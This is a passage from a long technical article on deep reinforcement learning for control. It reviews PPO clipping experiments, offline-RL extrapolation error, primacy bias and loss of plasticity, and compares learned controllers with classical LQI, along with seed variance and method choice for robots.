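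Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO performed about the same with and without clipping on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the clipped version scored 425 points higher, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Their comparison also favoured the unclipped version, because they searched for its best combination of changes but limited standard PPO to the published ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore summarises the result too broadly when it says that PPO performs indistinguishably with the clip disabled.

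Learning rates probably explain much of the gap between this result and the −0.39 from 2017. Schulman and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0003 when they removed the clip. Engstrom and colleagues searched over settings and chose learning rates for the unclipped actor that were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for clipped PPO. Small steps can keep the new policy close to the old one without a clip. The search also changed λ and other settings, so the learning rate may not be the only reason for the gap.

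### A quarter of a million agents

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Almost no agents would have learned if every setting had been drawn at random, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time around a good PPO configuration. They trained each combination with three seeds for one or two million steps and scored it by its average return over all of training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy.

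PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, probably because it can't handle data that become off-policy during repeated passes. These results fit the 2017 result better than the idea that the objective hardly matters, though the alternatives also included other ways of limiting policy change.

Starting the actor's last layer with much smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. This was one of the largest effects, though papers rarely mention the detail. With small weights, the initial actions have a mean near 0 in every state. A network with large initial weights starts with strong, arbitrary torques that training first has to undo. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, where larger values did better.

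Normalising the observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly reduced performance on Walker2d, so it is risky to assume that settings tuned on one task will work on another. Separate networks for the actor and critic did better than a shared network on four tasks. Clipping the critic's loss like the actor's, as the original PPO code did, lowered performance at every clipping threshold. Recomputing the advantages before each pass over the data worked better than reusing the old ones.

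Engstrom and colleagues needed to lower the learning rate during training to reach PPO's best returns, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this helped very little except on Ant, where it added 15%. The difference may be partly because Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged returns over the whole run, and slower learning near the end affects that average less than it affects the final return.

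Later summaries have reported these findings imprecisely. The economics survey lists observation normalisation, orthogonal initialisation and a falling learning rate as the three choices that mattered most in the larger study. The study supports the first, but found that the initialisation scheme made little difference apart from the scale of the last layer, and that the falling learning rate was secondary. The survey also describes the distinction between a true ending and a time limit as the most important detail, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it had no effect. Their episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the effect of wrongly setting the value to zero at the time limit shrinks by about two thirds for a target 100 steps earlier, so the error barely changes most targets in a long episode but would distort all of them in a 100-step episode.

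### Attempts to replace or adapt the clip

Wang and colleagues proposed fixing PPO by using the KL divergence instead of the ratio to determine when to intervene, and then reversing the gradient so that it pulls the policy back. They reported better returns and faster learning than with ordinary PPO on several benchmark tasks.

Newer proposals vary in how much of PPO's clipping they keep. *PPO-BR* (2025) retains the clip but widens its range when the policy's entropy is high and narrows it as the reward stops improving, which adds less than 2% to computing time. With only the entropy signal, it learned quickly at first but was less stable later, and with only the reward signal it was stable but slower. That experiment compares the two signals, so it doesn't show whether the probability ratio is the right quantity to limit. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) proposes a limit based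 on the overlap between the old and new policies. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the clip, but for text generation, where an action is a choice from a fixed vocabulary, so its results may not carry over to continuous actions such as torques.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyses clipping together with a learned critic. It treats clipping as a source of bias because clipping removes the gradients of only some samples. The analysis controls this bias by stopping the epochs when the KL divergence grows too large. A small divergence keeps most ratios close to 1, so few samples lose their gradient.

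The lesson of 2020 is that a new method and PPO should be compared using the same code and the same amount of tuning. *REFINEPPO* (2026), whose actor refines a proposed action in several rounds, follows this practice. It builds on the same public PPO program as its baseline and tunes each method separately, on 14 tasks with five seeds.

### How PPO's critic differs from SAC's

PPO's critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state under the current policy, whereas SAC's critic estimates the value of an action in a state. PPO therefore can't train the actor by differentiating the critic with respect to the action. It treats the advantage as a constant in the actor's loss, so the gradient passes only through the log-probability of the action.

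PPO's actor therefore can't move to a false peak between the actions in the data, as DDPG's can. It can only make actions more or less likely after the policy has tried them and the plant has responded. Errors in the critic's state values can still distort its updates. If V is too high by 1 in one state, the advantage of an action that leads there rises by γ(1 − λ), which is 0.05 with the usual γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and 0.99 with λ = 0. If V is too high by 1 in every state that follows, the excess adds up to 0.83 in a long episode, even with λ = 0.95. The next batch comes from the states the updated policy visits, and the rewards there give the critic new targets.

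PPO scores each action with a single number for all the motors together, so it needs many samples to separate their effects. If a six-motor robot samples a good action, PPO makes all six torques more likely, even if only one of them helped. At every update, SAC's critic estimates how changing each motor's torque would affect the expected return, so its actor can learn from far less data when those estimates are accurate.

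## Recognising a training run that is going wrong

The training data keep changing even when the plant stays the same, because an improving policy visits different states and earns different returns. A network that fits the current data well may be a bad starting point for learning from later data, and this alone can make a run fail.

The return shows that a run is failing but rarely shows why. One low return may only be due to the random seed, and a falling return looks much the same whether the critic's values have diverged or the actor's network has stopped learning. Other measurements can distinguish these failures, and logging most of them adds little overhead.

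### Predicted values and measured returns

One way to test a critic is to sample states from the replay buffer, run the current policy from each one and add up the discounted rewards. The average return should be close to the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over the same states. With γ = 0.99, runs of 500 steps are long enough, because later rewards have less than 1% of their original weight. For SAC, the measured return must include the entropy bonus from the second step onwards.

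Some errors can be detected without extra runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a predicted value of 150 must be wrong.

The critic's training loss is a poor substitute for this comparison because it can be low while the actor trains on badly inflated values. If every value is too high by 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the targets are too high by 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the bias adds only 0.1 to the difference between each value and its target.

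When the critic's predictions rise far above measured returns, the first thing to check is whether the target drops the γ·Q term after a fall. If it does, the actor is probably exploiting the critic's errors. TD3's smaller-value rule and limits on the critic's weights both address this. The evidence is in the section on actor-critic methods.

### Extrapolation error on fixed data

A learner with a fixed log of data can't correct an overestimated action by trying it out. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested how much this matters by training DDPG on the one-legged Hopper from three kinds of data, without letting it act:

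- Final buffer: all the transitions from another DDPG agent's million-step training run, with strong exploration noise to cover many states and actions.
- Concurrent: the buffer of a DDPG agent that was training at the same time. Both agents learned from the same transitions, but only one of them chose the actions.
- Imitation: a million transitions from a trained expert.

In all three cases, the passive agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The concurrent result is the most striking, because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. The active agent's value estimates were stable, while the passive agent's were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's data, the passive agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took.

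The cause is the term Q(s', μ(s')) in the target, which may use the value of an action that isn't in the log. On the plant x' = 1.1x + u, suppose the log comes from the halving policy with a little noise. At x = 0.5, all the logged pushes are close to −0.3, where the true Q-value is −0.08. The critic learns the correct value and slope there, but extrapolates linearly and predicts +0.37 for the push −1, whose true value is −0.26. The actor moves to −1, which is worse than the logged push, and the impossible positive value enters the targets of earlier states.

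Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. It comes mainly from actions missing from the log, but also from inexact estimates of the transition probabilities when the log is finite and the plant is random. The training loss adds to the error by giving little weight to actions that are rare in the log, even if the current policy chooses them all the time. To detect the problem, an engineer can track the predicted values and how far the policy's actions are from the recorded actions in similar states.

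### Constrained actions and pessimistic values

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, only considers actions similar to those in the log. A generative model trained on the log proposes n actions for the current state, a small network shifts each one by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The target also uses this restricted choice:

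y = r + γ · max over candidates a' of [ λ · min(Q₁', Q₂') + (1 − λ) · max(Q₁', Q₂') ].

A λ close to 1 gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises states where the two critics disagree. BCQ imitates the logged behaviour when it uses one candidate and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when it uses many candidates and a large Φ.

On all three tests, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were stable. It also clearly beat a noisy demonstrator that chose 30% of its actions at random. When the data came from an expert without added noise, plain imitation did better. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari, using data from a single policy. Standard off-policy methods did worse than both that policy and an online DQN. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best, and the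 strongest algorithms were also the ones with stable value estimates.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, leaves the actor free and lowers the values of actions outside the log instead. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

β · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ].

The first term is largest when some action has a high value, and the second reduces the penalty when logged actions have high values. At x = 0.5, the predicted values are +0.37 for the unlogged push and −0.08 for the logged one. The slope of the penalty is +0.61β for the unlogged value and −0.61β for the logged one, so training lowers the unlogged value and raises the logged one. If β is too large, every action that departs from the log gets a low predicted value, and the policy learns little more than to imitate the logged actions.

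Later methods combine the two ideas for harder settings. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small log from the real machine and a larger one from a machine or simulator with different dynamics. For transitions in the real log, the target uses the best action that the log supports. For transitions in the larger log, several models trained on the real log each predict a next state, and the target uses the lowest of the resulting values.

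They prove that such values don't exceed the best value achievable with logged actions, provided the set of next states considered includes the real ones. But the values can be too low by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where ε is the radius of that set and K is the fastest rate at which Q changes with the state. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a radius of 0.01 can lower a value by almost 2.

A policy that learns well from a log can still perform badly when the robot changes. Qiao and colleagues trained an earlier method on a full expert log for Hopper plus a million transitions from a Hopper with restricted joints. The return fell by 40.9% under a medium change in the robot's kinematics and by 72.4% under a severe one, and fell further when training used only a tenth of the expert log. The test covers one method on one robot, but it illustrates why offline RL researchers were still working on dynamics mismatch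 as well as extrapolation in 2025. Qiao and colleagues report that their own method outperformed strong alternatives under several such changes.

### Overfitting to early data

A replay buffer holds few transitions at the start of training, so the networks train on the earliest ones again and again. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case of this with SAC on a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained as usual. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still hadn't recovered.

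In a less artificial experiment, SAC with nine updates per environment step performed poorly on the same robot. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the failed agent's buffer to a new agent with randomly initialised networks, and the new agent's return quickly rose to nearly the best possible level. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from them.

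This appears to contradict the concurrent experiment on Hopper, where a second agent failed on a successful agent's data. Unlike that agent, the fresh SAC agent could also act, so new transitions corrected its overestimates. A fresh network used to diagnose a stalled run therefore needs to collect data too, or extrapolation error may hide the cause of the stall.

The remedy is the periodic reset that BRO also uses. For SAC, Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised everything except the buffer every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, a related method that learns from images, they reset the last three of seven layers. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) with ten seeds per task and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

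| Method | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 501 [389–609] | 656 [549–753] |
| DrQ | 569 [475–662] | 762 [704–815] |

The evidence is stronger for DrQ, because the two intervals for SAC overlap. The benefit also depends on the task. On Cheetah Run, where ordinary SAC already succeeded, resets only lowered the return briefly, while on Hopper Hop and Humanoid Run the agents later exceeded their earlier level. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. A reset is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine, which would be unable to walk properly for several thousand steps.

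### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also lose the ability to learn after long training on varied data, even if they were not first trained on a small dataset. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk forwards, and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million time steps. The best way to walk depends on the friction, so the agent had to relearn after each change. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. A healthy learner's return would have dropped at each change and recovered afterwards.

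PPO also failed when the floor's friction was constant. Its average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Many benchmark runs stop after one to three million steps, which is too early to show the collapse.

Three internal measurements got worse along with the return. Most units in the network became dormant, meaning their output hardly ever changed. If a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every input, no gradient passes through it and its incoming weights stop changing. The rank of the hidden layer also fell, so the remaining units carried increasingly redundant information. The weights kept growing, which tends to slow learning.

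Dohare and colleagues tested several remedies on the changing floor:

- Tuning the Adam optimiser delayed the decline. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a sudden large gradient can produce a step about three times the learning rate (0.1/√0.001 = 3.2). With equal decay rates, the step can't exceed the learning rate.
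- L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, largely prevented the loss. On the constant floor, however, the weights became so small that the ant could not commit to a good gait.
- Continual backpropagation, combined with a little L2 regularisation, worked best overall. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, and occasionally reinitialises the unit with the lowest score. The new unit's outgoing weights start at 0, so the replacement doesn't disturb the current policy. A grace period protects it from immediate replacement.

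DQN has the same problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its successor Rainbow performed poorly on sequences of changing Atari tasks. Replacing ReLU with CReLU reduced the loss of plasticity but did not make the agents reuse what they had learned earlier. CReLU outputs both the positive and the negative part of its input, so one of them is always active.

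### The policy's standard deviation as a cause

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 seeds and also recorded σ, the standard deviation of PPO's actions. With standard PPO, σ shrank sharply as the return collapsed. It stayed much larger with L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation.

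A small σ makes PPO's updates harder to control. For a typical action, about σ from the mean, the slope of log π with respect to the mean is roughly 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, gradients grow 10 times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, so a learning rate that used to be safe may overshoot. A policy with little randomness also tries few new actions after the friction changes.

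To test whether σ itself mattered, Grieco and colleagues trained standard PPO without L2 regularisation but made σ follow the values recorded in the L2 runs. The return was about the same as with L2. In another test, they let σ shrink as in standard PPO but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the return stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Smaller steps can therefore prevent collapse without restoring the policy's ability to adapt.

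The comparison also changes the ranking of the remedies. Dohare and colleagues had evaluated policies with their exploration noise, which differed between methods. When Grieco and colleagues used only the mean action, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than L2. They conclude that σ fully explains why these remedies work. Matching σ was enough to match L2 for this ant, but dormant units may still do harm elsewhere, and PPO can also collapse while its actions remain very random.

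### Collapsing representations in PPO

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied the features of PPO's actor, meaning the outputs of its last hidden layer. They measured the feature rank, the smallest number of directions that capture 99% of the variation in the features across a batch of states. The rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight MuJoCo settings (four robots, each with two activation functions). The features' inputs grew in every case. The return collapsed in three of the games and on three of the four robots.

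More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier. In the clearest example, an Atari game, the critic's rank was still high when the actor failed, so an actor can fail while its critic is still healthy. The entropy of the actions was also high, because almost every unit was dead and the network output the same nearly random distribution in all states. Someone who logged only the entropy would have seen what looked like plenty of exploration. Measuring how much the actor's output varied between states would have revealed the failure.

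PPO's clipping could not stop this because the states shared features. Suppose only one feature is left, with a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the actor's mean is a weight times this feature. An update that moves the mean by 0.05 in x moves it by 0.15 in y. With σ = 0.5 and sampled actions one standard deviation above the old means, the probability ratio becomes 1.10 in x and 1.29 in y. The sample from y is now past the clipping limit of 1.2 and contributes no gradient, but the gradient from the x sample still raises the ratio in y. In a network with many different features, updates for x and y would interfere less.

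Moalla and colleagues also tested how well the networks could still learn. They trained saved copies of the networks for a fixed number of updates to reproduce the outputs of a random network, then measured the remaining error. This error rose sharply around the collapse, which helps explain why the agents didn't recover. The test is useful because it measures learning ability directly and doesn't depend on the data the policy collects.

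One remedy, proximal feature optimisation (PFO), penalises the squared change in the features' pre-activations between the old and new policies. It raised the features' rank, reduced the number of dead units and eliminated the collapse in two Atari games. Changes to Adam also helped in some games but didn't reliably prevent a collapse. Letting the actor and critic share their hidden layers helped when rewards were frequent but hurt when they were rare. The networks tested were small and had no normalisation or weight decay, so these failures may be less common in newer designs.

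### Failures in large-scale training

The same failures can occur even when training uses thousands of simulated robots at once, which provides more varied data. Grieco and colleagues trained PPO on 4,096 simulated robot arms, collecting 98,304 transitions per iteration. When they periodically reset σ, gradients and curvature followed its changes roughly as the theory predicts. They then locked one joint of the trained arm and continued training. Across 30 seeds, a single reset of σ to its initial value led to much faster adaptation than continuing with the shrunken value.

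On a real arm, the policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average over 50 target positions, while the best alternative scored −0.009. Only one policy per method was tested on the arm, each taken from the 100th iteration after the change, when the policy trained with the reset had already solved the task in simulation. The real test therefore confirms that the reset speeds up adaptation, but doesn't show that the alternatives would have remained worse with more training.

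Off-policy methods can show a different pattern at this scale. In Lu and colleagues' FastDSAC experiments on a simulated humanoid, FastSAC, an earlier method for parallel training, learned very quickly, peaked early and then declined. FastDSAC, which limits the target actions, kept improving. It showed no late decline with up to 1,024 simulators or with two, four or eight updates per step. The extra updates mainly sped up early learning.

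Lu and colleagues describe this as preserved plasticity, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They measured returns over three seeds, not dormant units, rank or the ability to fit new targets. Their explanation for the benefit is also incomplete. The default limit keeps the target action within 0.001 of the policy's mean, which removes nearly all the randomness, yet using the mean itself did worse. The entropy term may explain some of the difference, because the limit adds about 6.9 per motor to the log-probability. A late decline like FastSAC's could come from noisy critic targets or from networks that have stopped learning, and a return curve doesn't show which.

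### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted values far above measured returns | Actor exploiting the critic's errors, or a fault at episode ends | Run the policy from stored states; compare values with the largest possible return |
| Values diverge while training on a fixed log | Extrapolation error | Measure how far the policy's actions are from logged actions in similar states |
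| Off-policy return stalls with many updates per step | Overfitting to early data | Give the buffer to fresh networks and let them collect data as well |
| PPO's return collapses as σ shrinks | Steep gradients and too little exploration | Reset σ at an earlier checkpoint and resume training |
| Entropy is high but actions hardly depend on the state | Collapsed features | Log feature rank, dead units and variation of the output between states |
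| Each new condition takes longer to learn | Loss of plasticity | Train old and new checkpoints on the same random targets with the same number of updates |

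## Choosing a method for a control task

Even without these faults, training can take too long or need more data than the machine can supply. The choice of method depends mostly on how difficult it is to collect interaction data, whether a fast simulator exists, how many motors the policy controls, how smooth its commands must be and how much time is available for tuning.

### Steps against hours

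A method is sample-efficient if it reaches a given return in few environment steps. Its wall-clock time is roughly

steps × time per step + updates × time per update.

Suppose method A needs a million steps and a million updates, method B needs 50 million steps but only 100,000 updates, and each update takes 5 milliseconds. On a real robot arm that acts 20 times a second, A takes 15 hours and B takes 29 days. In a simulator that produces 100,000 steps a second, A takes 84 minutes, nearly all of it spent on updates, and B takes 17 minutes.

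One rule of thumb is to use off-policy methods on real machines and PPO in parallel simulation. PPO discards old data, but this matters little when a simulator can produce new data quickly. The rule is less reliable for robots with many joints, because contacts and rough terrain slow the simulator down and a batch from the current policy covers only a small part of a large space of states and actions.

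### Off-policy training in thousands of simulators

FastTD3 and FastSAC are versions of TD3 and SAC for massively parallel simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) used them to train two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to follow velocity commands. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The simulator varied friction, mass, motor gains and delays, and pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds. Both methods learned clearly faster than PPO in wall-clock time, and PPO struggled when the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds.

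The recipe departs from standard TD3 and SAC by using layer normalisation and batches of up to about 8,000 transitions, and by averaging the two critics' values. TD3's rule of taking the smaller value made FastSAC worse here. Each joint's action range is the distance from its default position to its limit. Seo and colleagues also cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, where humanoid projects often use more than 20, and increased the penalties gradually as the robots learned to stay up longer.

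FlashSAC, from 2026, uses larger networks and fewer updates. Its networks have 2.5 million parameters, compared with about 0.2 million for FastTD3. It makes two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, with 2,048 transitions per batch. Each transition is therefore used in about four updates on average, fewer than in the PPO and SAC settings described earlier.

To keep its large critic stable, FlashSAC combines CrossQ's shared normalisation with limits on weights and features, reward scaling and a distributional critic like SimbaV2's. For exploration, it holds each noise vector for 1 to 16 steps. Roughly 60% last only one step, but the longer ones push the robot consistently in one direction. Without this repetition, training was slower and final scores were lower.

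*FlashSAC* compares its method with FastTD3 and PPO on 25 tasks in fast simulators. FlashSAC and FastTD3 trained for 50 million steps per task, while PPO trained for 200 million and used about three times FlashSAC's computation. On the 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, which have 6 to 12 action dimensions, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO. On the ten tasks with robot hands and humanoids, which have 16 to 37 action dimensions, it reached clearly higher returns in less time. FastTD3 often failed or did poorly, even on some of the simpler tasks, such as walking with a four-legged robot. FlashSAC used the same settings for every task except for the discount factor, while the other methods had settings tuned for each task.

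FlashSAC's advantage over PPO also appeared on a real G1 robot with 29 joints. The robot walked on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training with FlashSAC and about 3 hours with PPO. Climbing stairs required about 4 hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 hours with PPO.

### What these comparisons leave open

PPO had more steps and more computation in the simulated tests, so a lack of either can't explain its lower returns on the humanoids and hands. The hardware comparison is less controlled. The main text of *FlashSAC* describes the reward coefficients as identical, but the appendix lists a penalty on changes between successive actions of 0.5 for FlashSAC and 0.01 for PPO. PPO also had a penalty of 200 for falling, while FlashSAC had a small bonus for staying up. According to the appendix, each method needed its own weights to work on the real robot, so the training times reflect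 the difference in rewards as well as in algorithms.

The clock times for the simulated tasks are also estimates. Each is the simulation time measured for that task plus an update time measured on one benchmark task and reused for the others. These estimates are accurate enough to detect a threefold difference but not a 10% one.

Neither set of experiments measured how quickly the return falls as conditions move outside the training range. The real stairs were deeper than the simulated ones (60 cm versus 32 cm), but they were 15 cm high, well within the trained range of 0 to 23 cm. Training speed is a poor indicator of robustness, although faster training leaves more time to test for it.

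The results for FastSAC also conflict, since Lu and colleagues saw it peak early and then decline on a simulated humanoid. Even so, I would no longer treat PPO as the default for humanoids and robot hands. For a gripper or a four-legged robot, the gain from replacing a working PPO program looks small.

### A classical controller with the same objective

Some control tasks don't need a neural network. A linear-quadratic integral controller (LQI) multiplies the state by fixed gains, which an engineer calculates from a linear model of the plant. For the plant x' = 1.1x + u with a cost of x² + u² per step, solving one quadratic equation gives the best rule, u = −0.70x, without any training data. If a constant disturbance added 0.1 to the position at every step, x would settle at 0.17 under this rule instead of 0. LQI therefore also includes the sum of past errors in the state, so the control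 input keeps adjusting until the error is gone.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared LQI with DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and plans with it. The reward for the learning methods was the negative of LQI's cost function. The four plants were a chemical reactor that first responds in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, the steering of an underwater vehicle, and the altitude of a real 27-gram quadrotor.

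In the table, "error" is the squared tracking error summed over time, and "variation" is the sum of all changes in the command, so high variation means rough control. The spring and underwater tests included disturbances and sensor noise. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Plant and measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor, error | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
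| Reactor, variation | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Masses and spring, error | 6.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Masses and spring, variation | 106 | 109 | 43 | 81 | 87 |
| Underwater vehicle, error | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Underwater vehicle, variation | 12 | 141 | 144 | 143 | 150 |
| Real quadrotor, error | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Real quadrotor, variation | 18.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

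LQI tracked best on the spring system and the real quadrotor. On the reactor, all four learned policies had lower errors than LQI but used more control effort. This doesn't mean that they optimised better, because LQI exactly minimises the shared cost function on a linear plant without limits, so a policy with a lower error must do worse on another term of that function. The table has one value per method and no spread between training runs, so small differences mean little.

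On the underwater vehicle, which is nonlinear, the learned policies tracked far better than LQI, but their commands varied more than ten times as much. The cost function penalised large commands but not rapid changes, so training did not discourage the policies from reacting to sensor noise. Without noise and disturbances, the variation in PPO's commands was only 11. Where smooth commands matter, the reward should penalise changes between successive actions, as both humanoid projects did.

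LQI failed in a harder underwater test that limited how far and how fast the rudder could move and added dynamics missing from the model. Its oscillations grew without bound, whereas all four learned policies reached the target, although they overshot by 20% to 58%. While the rudder is at its limit, LQI's running sum of the error keeps growing, which makes the controller overshoot badly. A standard remedy for this problem, called windup, is to stop the sum while the rudder is at its limit. The tested LQI evidently lacked this remedy, so the result is better evidence about that version than about classical control.

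Stability margins were also mixed. On the spring system, LQI could tolerate an 11-fold increase in loop gain, while the learned policies could tolerate increases of only 18% to 39%. But LQI could tolerate only 0.17 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.52 seconds for TD3. Agyei and colleagues concluded that the learned controllers weren't significantly better than a simple feedback controller, though they saw promise in using them for higher-level decisions.

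A classical controller is preferable when a linear model describes the plant well over its operating range, the actuators rarely reach their limits, and someone has to justify the stability margins. Learning becomes more attractive when the plant is strongly nonlinear, contacts change, or the objective is hard to express as a quadratic cost.

Reinforcement learning can also work together with a PID controller, which computes its command from the error, the error's sum over time and its rate of change. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), describes PID as inexpensive and well understood but limited on nonlinear or changing plants. Reinforcement learning can tune the controller's gains or choose the target temperature while leaving the control loop in place. Similarly,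 the G1's policy chooses joint positions 50 times a second, and a simple feedback controller turns them into torques 200 times a second.

### How much depends on the seed

The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the exploration noise, and it can affect the outcome more than the choice of method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) drew attention to such problems when many papers reported only a few runs.

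Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the spread across 100 runs per task. The table shows their averages, converted to the 0–1,000 scale of the DeepMind Control Suite. A run's score is its average return over all of training, so slow learning also lowers it. The gap is the difference between the 5th and 95th percentile scores.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
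| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 10 million | 1 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Median score, 48 tasks | 289 | 264 | 398 | 407 |
| Gap between bad and good runs, 21 tasks | 293 | 199 | 120 | 182 |

The gap includes only tasks where every method's good runs scored at least 200, because a method that always fails would look consistent. PPO had the largest gap, despite having ten times as much data as SAC. Layer normalisation and a related technique narrowed the gap for PPO but hardly changed it for SAC. Tanaka and Mahmood ran one simulator at a time, so PPO's gap could be different with thousands of simulators running in parallel.

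Only about 32% of the distributions of results across runs were compatible with a normal distribution. When PPO was trained to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, and all the failed runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three runs and 3% with ten.

### How many runs a comparison needs

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the usual formula gives

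n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which applies this calculation to reinforcement learning for language models, a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds and a gain of 2 points needs about a hundred.

In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, PPO's standard deviation averaged 112 points on the Control Suite scale. With that spread, detecting a 100-point difference between two variants takes 20 runs of each, and detecting a 50-point difference takes nearly 80. For SAC, whose standard deviation averaged 66 points, the same comparisons take 7 and 27 runs of each variant. These estimates are most reliable when the results are roughly normal, so they may be too low for a method that either succeeds or fails.

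A few runs can give a wrong estimate of the spread in results. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, repeated training with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. The benchmark reports results from ten seeds, which still left intervals about 30% wide on the hardest tasks.

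Ten runs per method seems a sensible minimum when each run takes little compute, but it can only support claims about large differences. Plotting every run is better than showing only a mean, because a mean can hide a group of failed runs. The methods also need equal tuning effort, and the seeds used for tuning shouldn't count in the final comparison.

### An arm and a legged robot

Suppose an engineer has no simulator and can run a real robot arm for only three hours. At 20 actions a second, the arm would produce 216,000 transitions. With the settings mentioned earlier for a simulated humanoid, PPO collects 65,536 transitions per iteration, so it would complete only three iterations. With 2,048 transitions per iteration, it would complete about 105, but it would still use each transition only ten times.

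SAC is a better starting point, since it taught a real four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 training steps. Other candidates are CrossQ with constant weight sizes and FlashSAC's configuration for a single environment. That FlashSAC configuration makes one update per step with batches of 512, and it outperformed PPO on 40 simulated tasks. DecQN also reuses old data, but its full-force commands could damage the gears. If the three hours are a finished recording and the arm can't collect more data, the engineer needs BCQ, CQL or another offline method. If the arm only has to follow known paths, a classical controller may need no training data.

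The engineer can run only a few seeds here, and one result is weak evidence. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four seeds of the same method, each trained on 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts on a real robot arm. That method imitates recorded movements, but an engineer who trains any agent once and sees nine successes has the same problem. If the first run stalls, the engineer can use its replay buffer to train a new agent.

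If the machine is a legged robot and a graphics card can simulate 4,096 copies of it at once, data are no longer the constraint. At 50 actions a second, 50 million steps amount to 278 hours of robot time, or about four minutes for each copy. The engineer can therefore choose a method by training time, final return and reliability.

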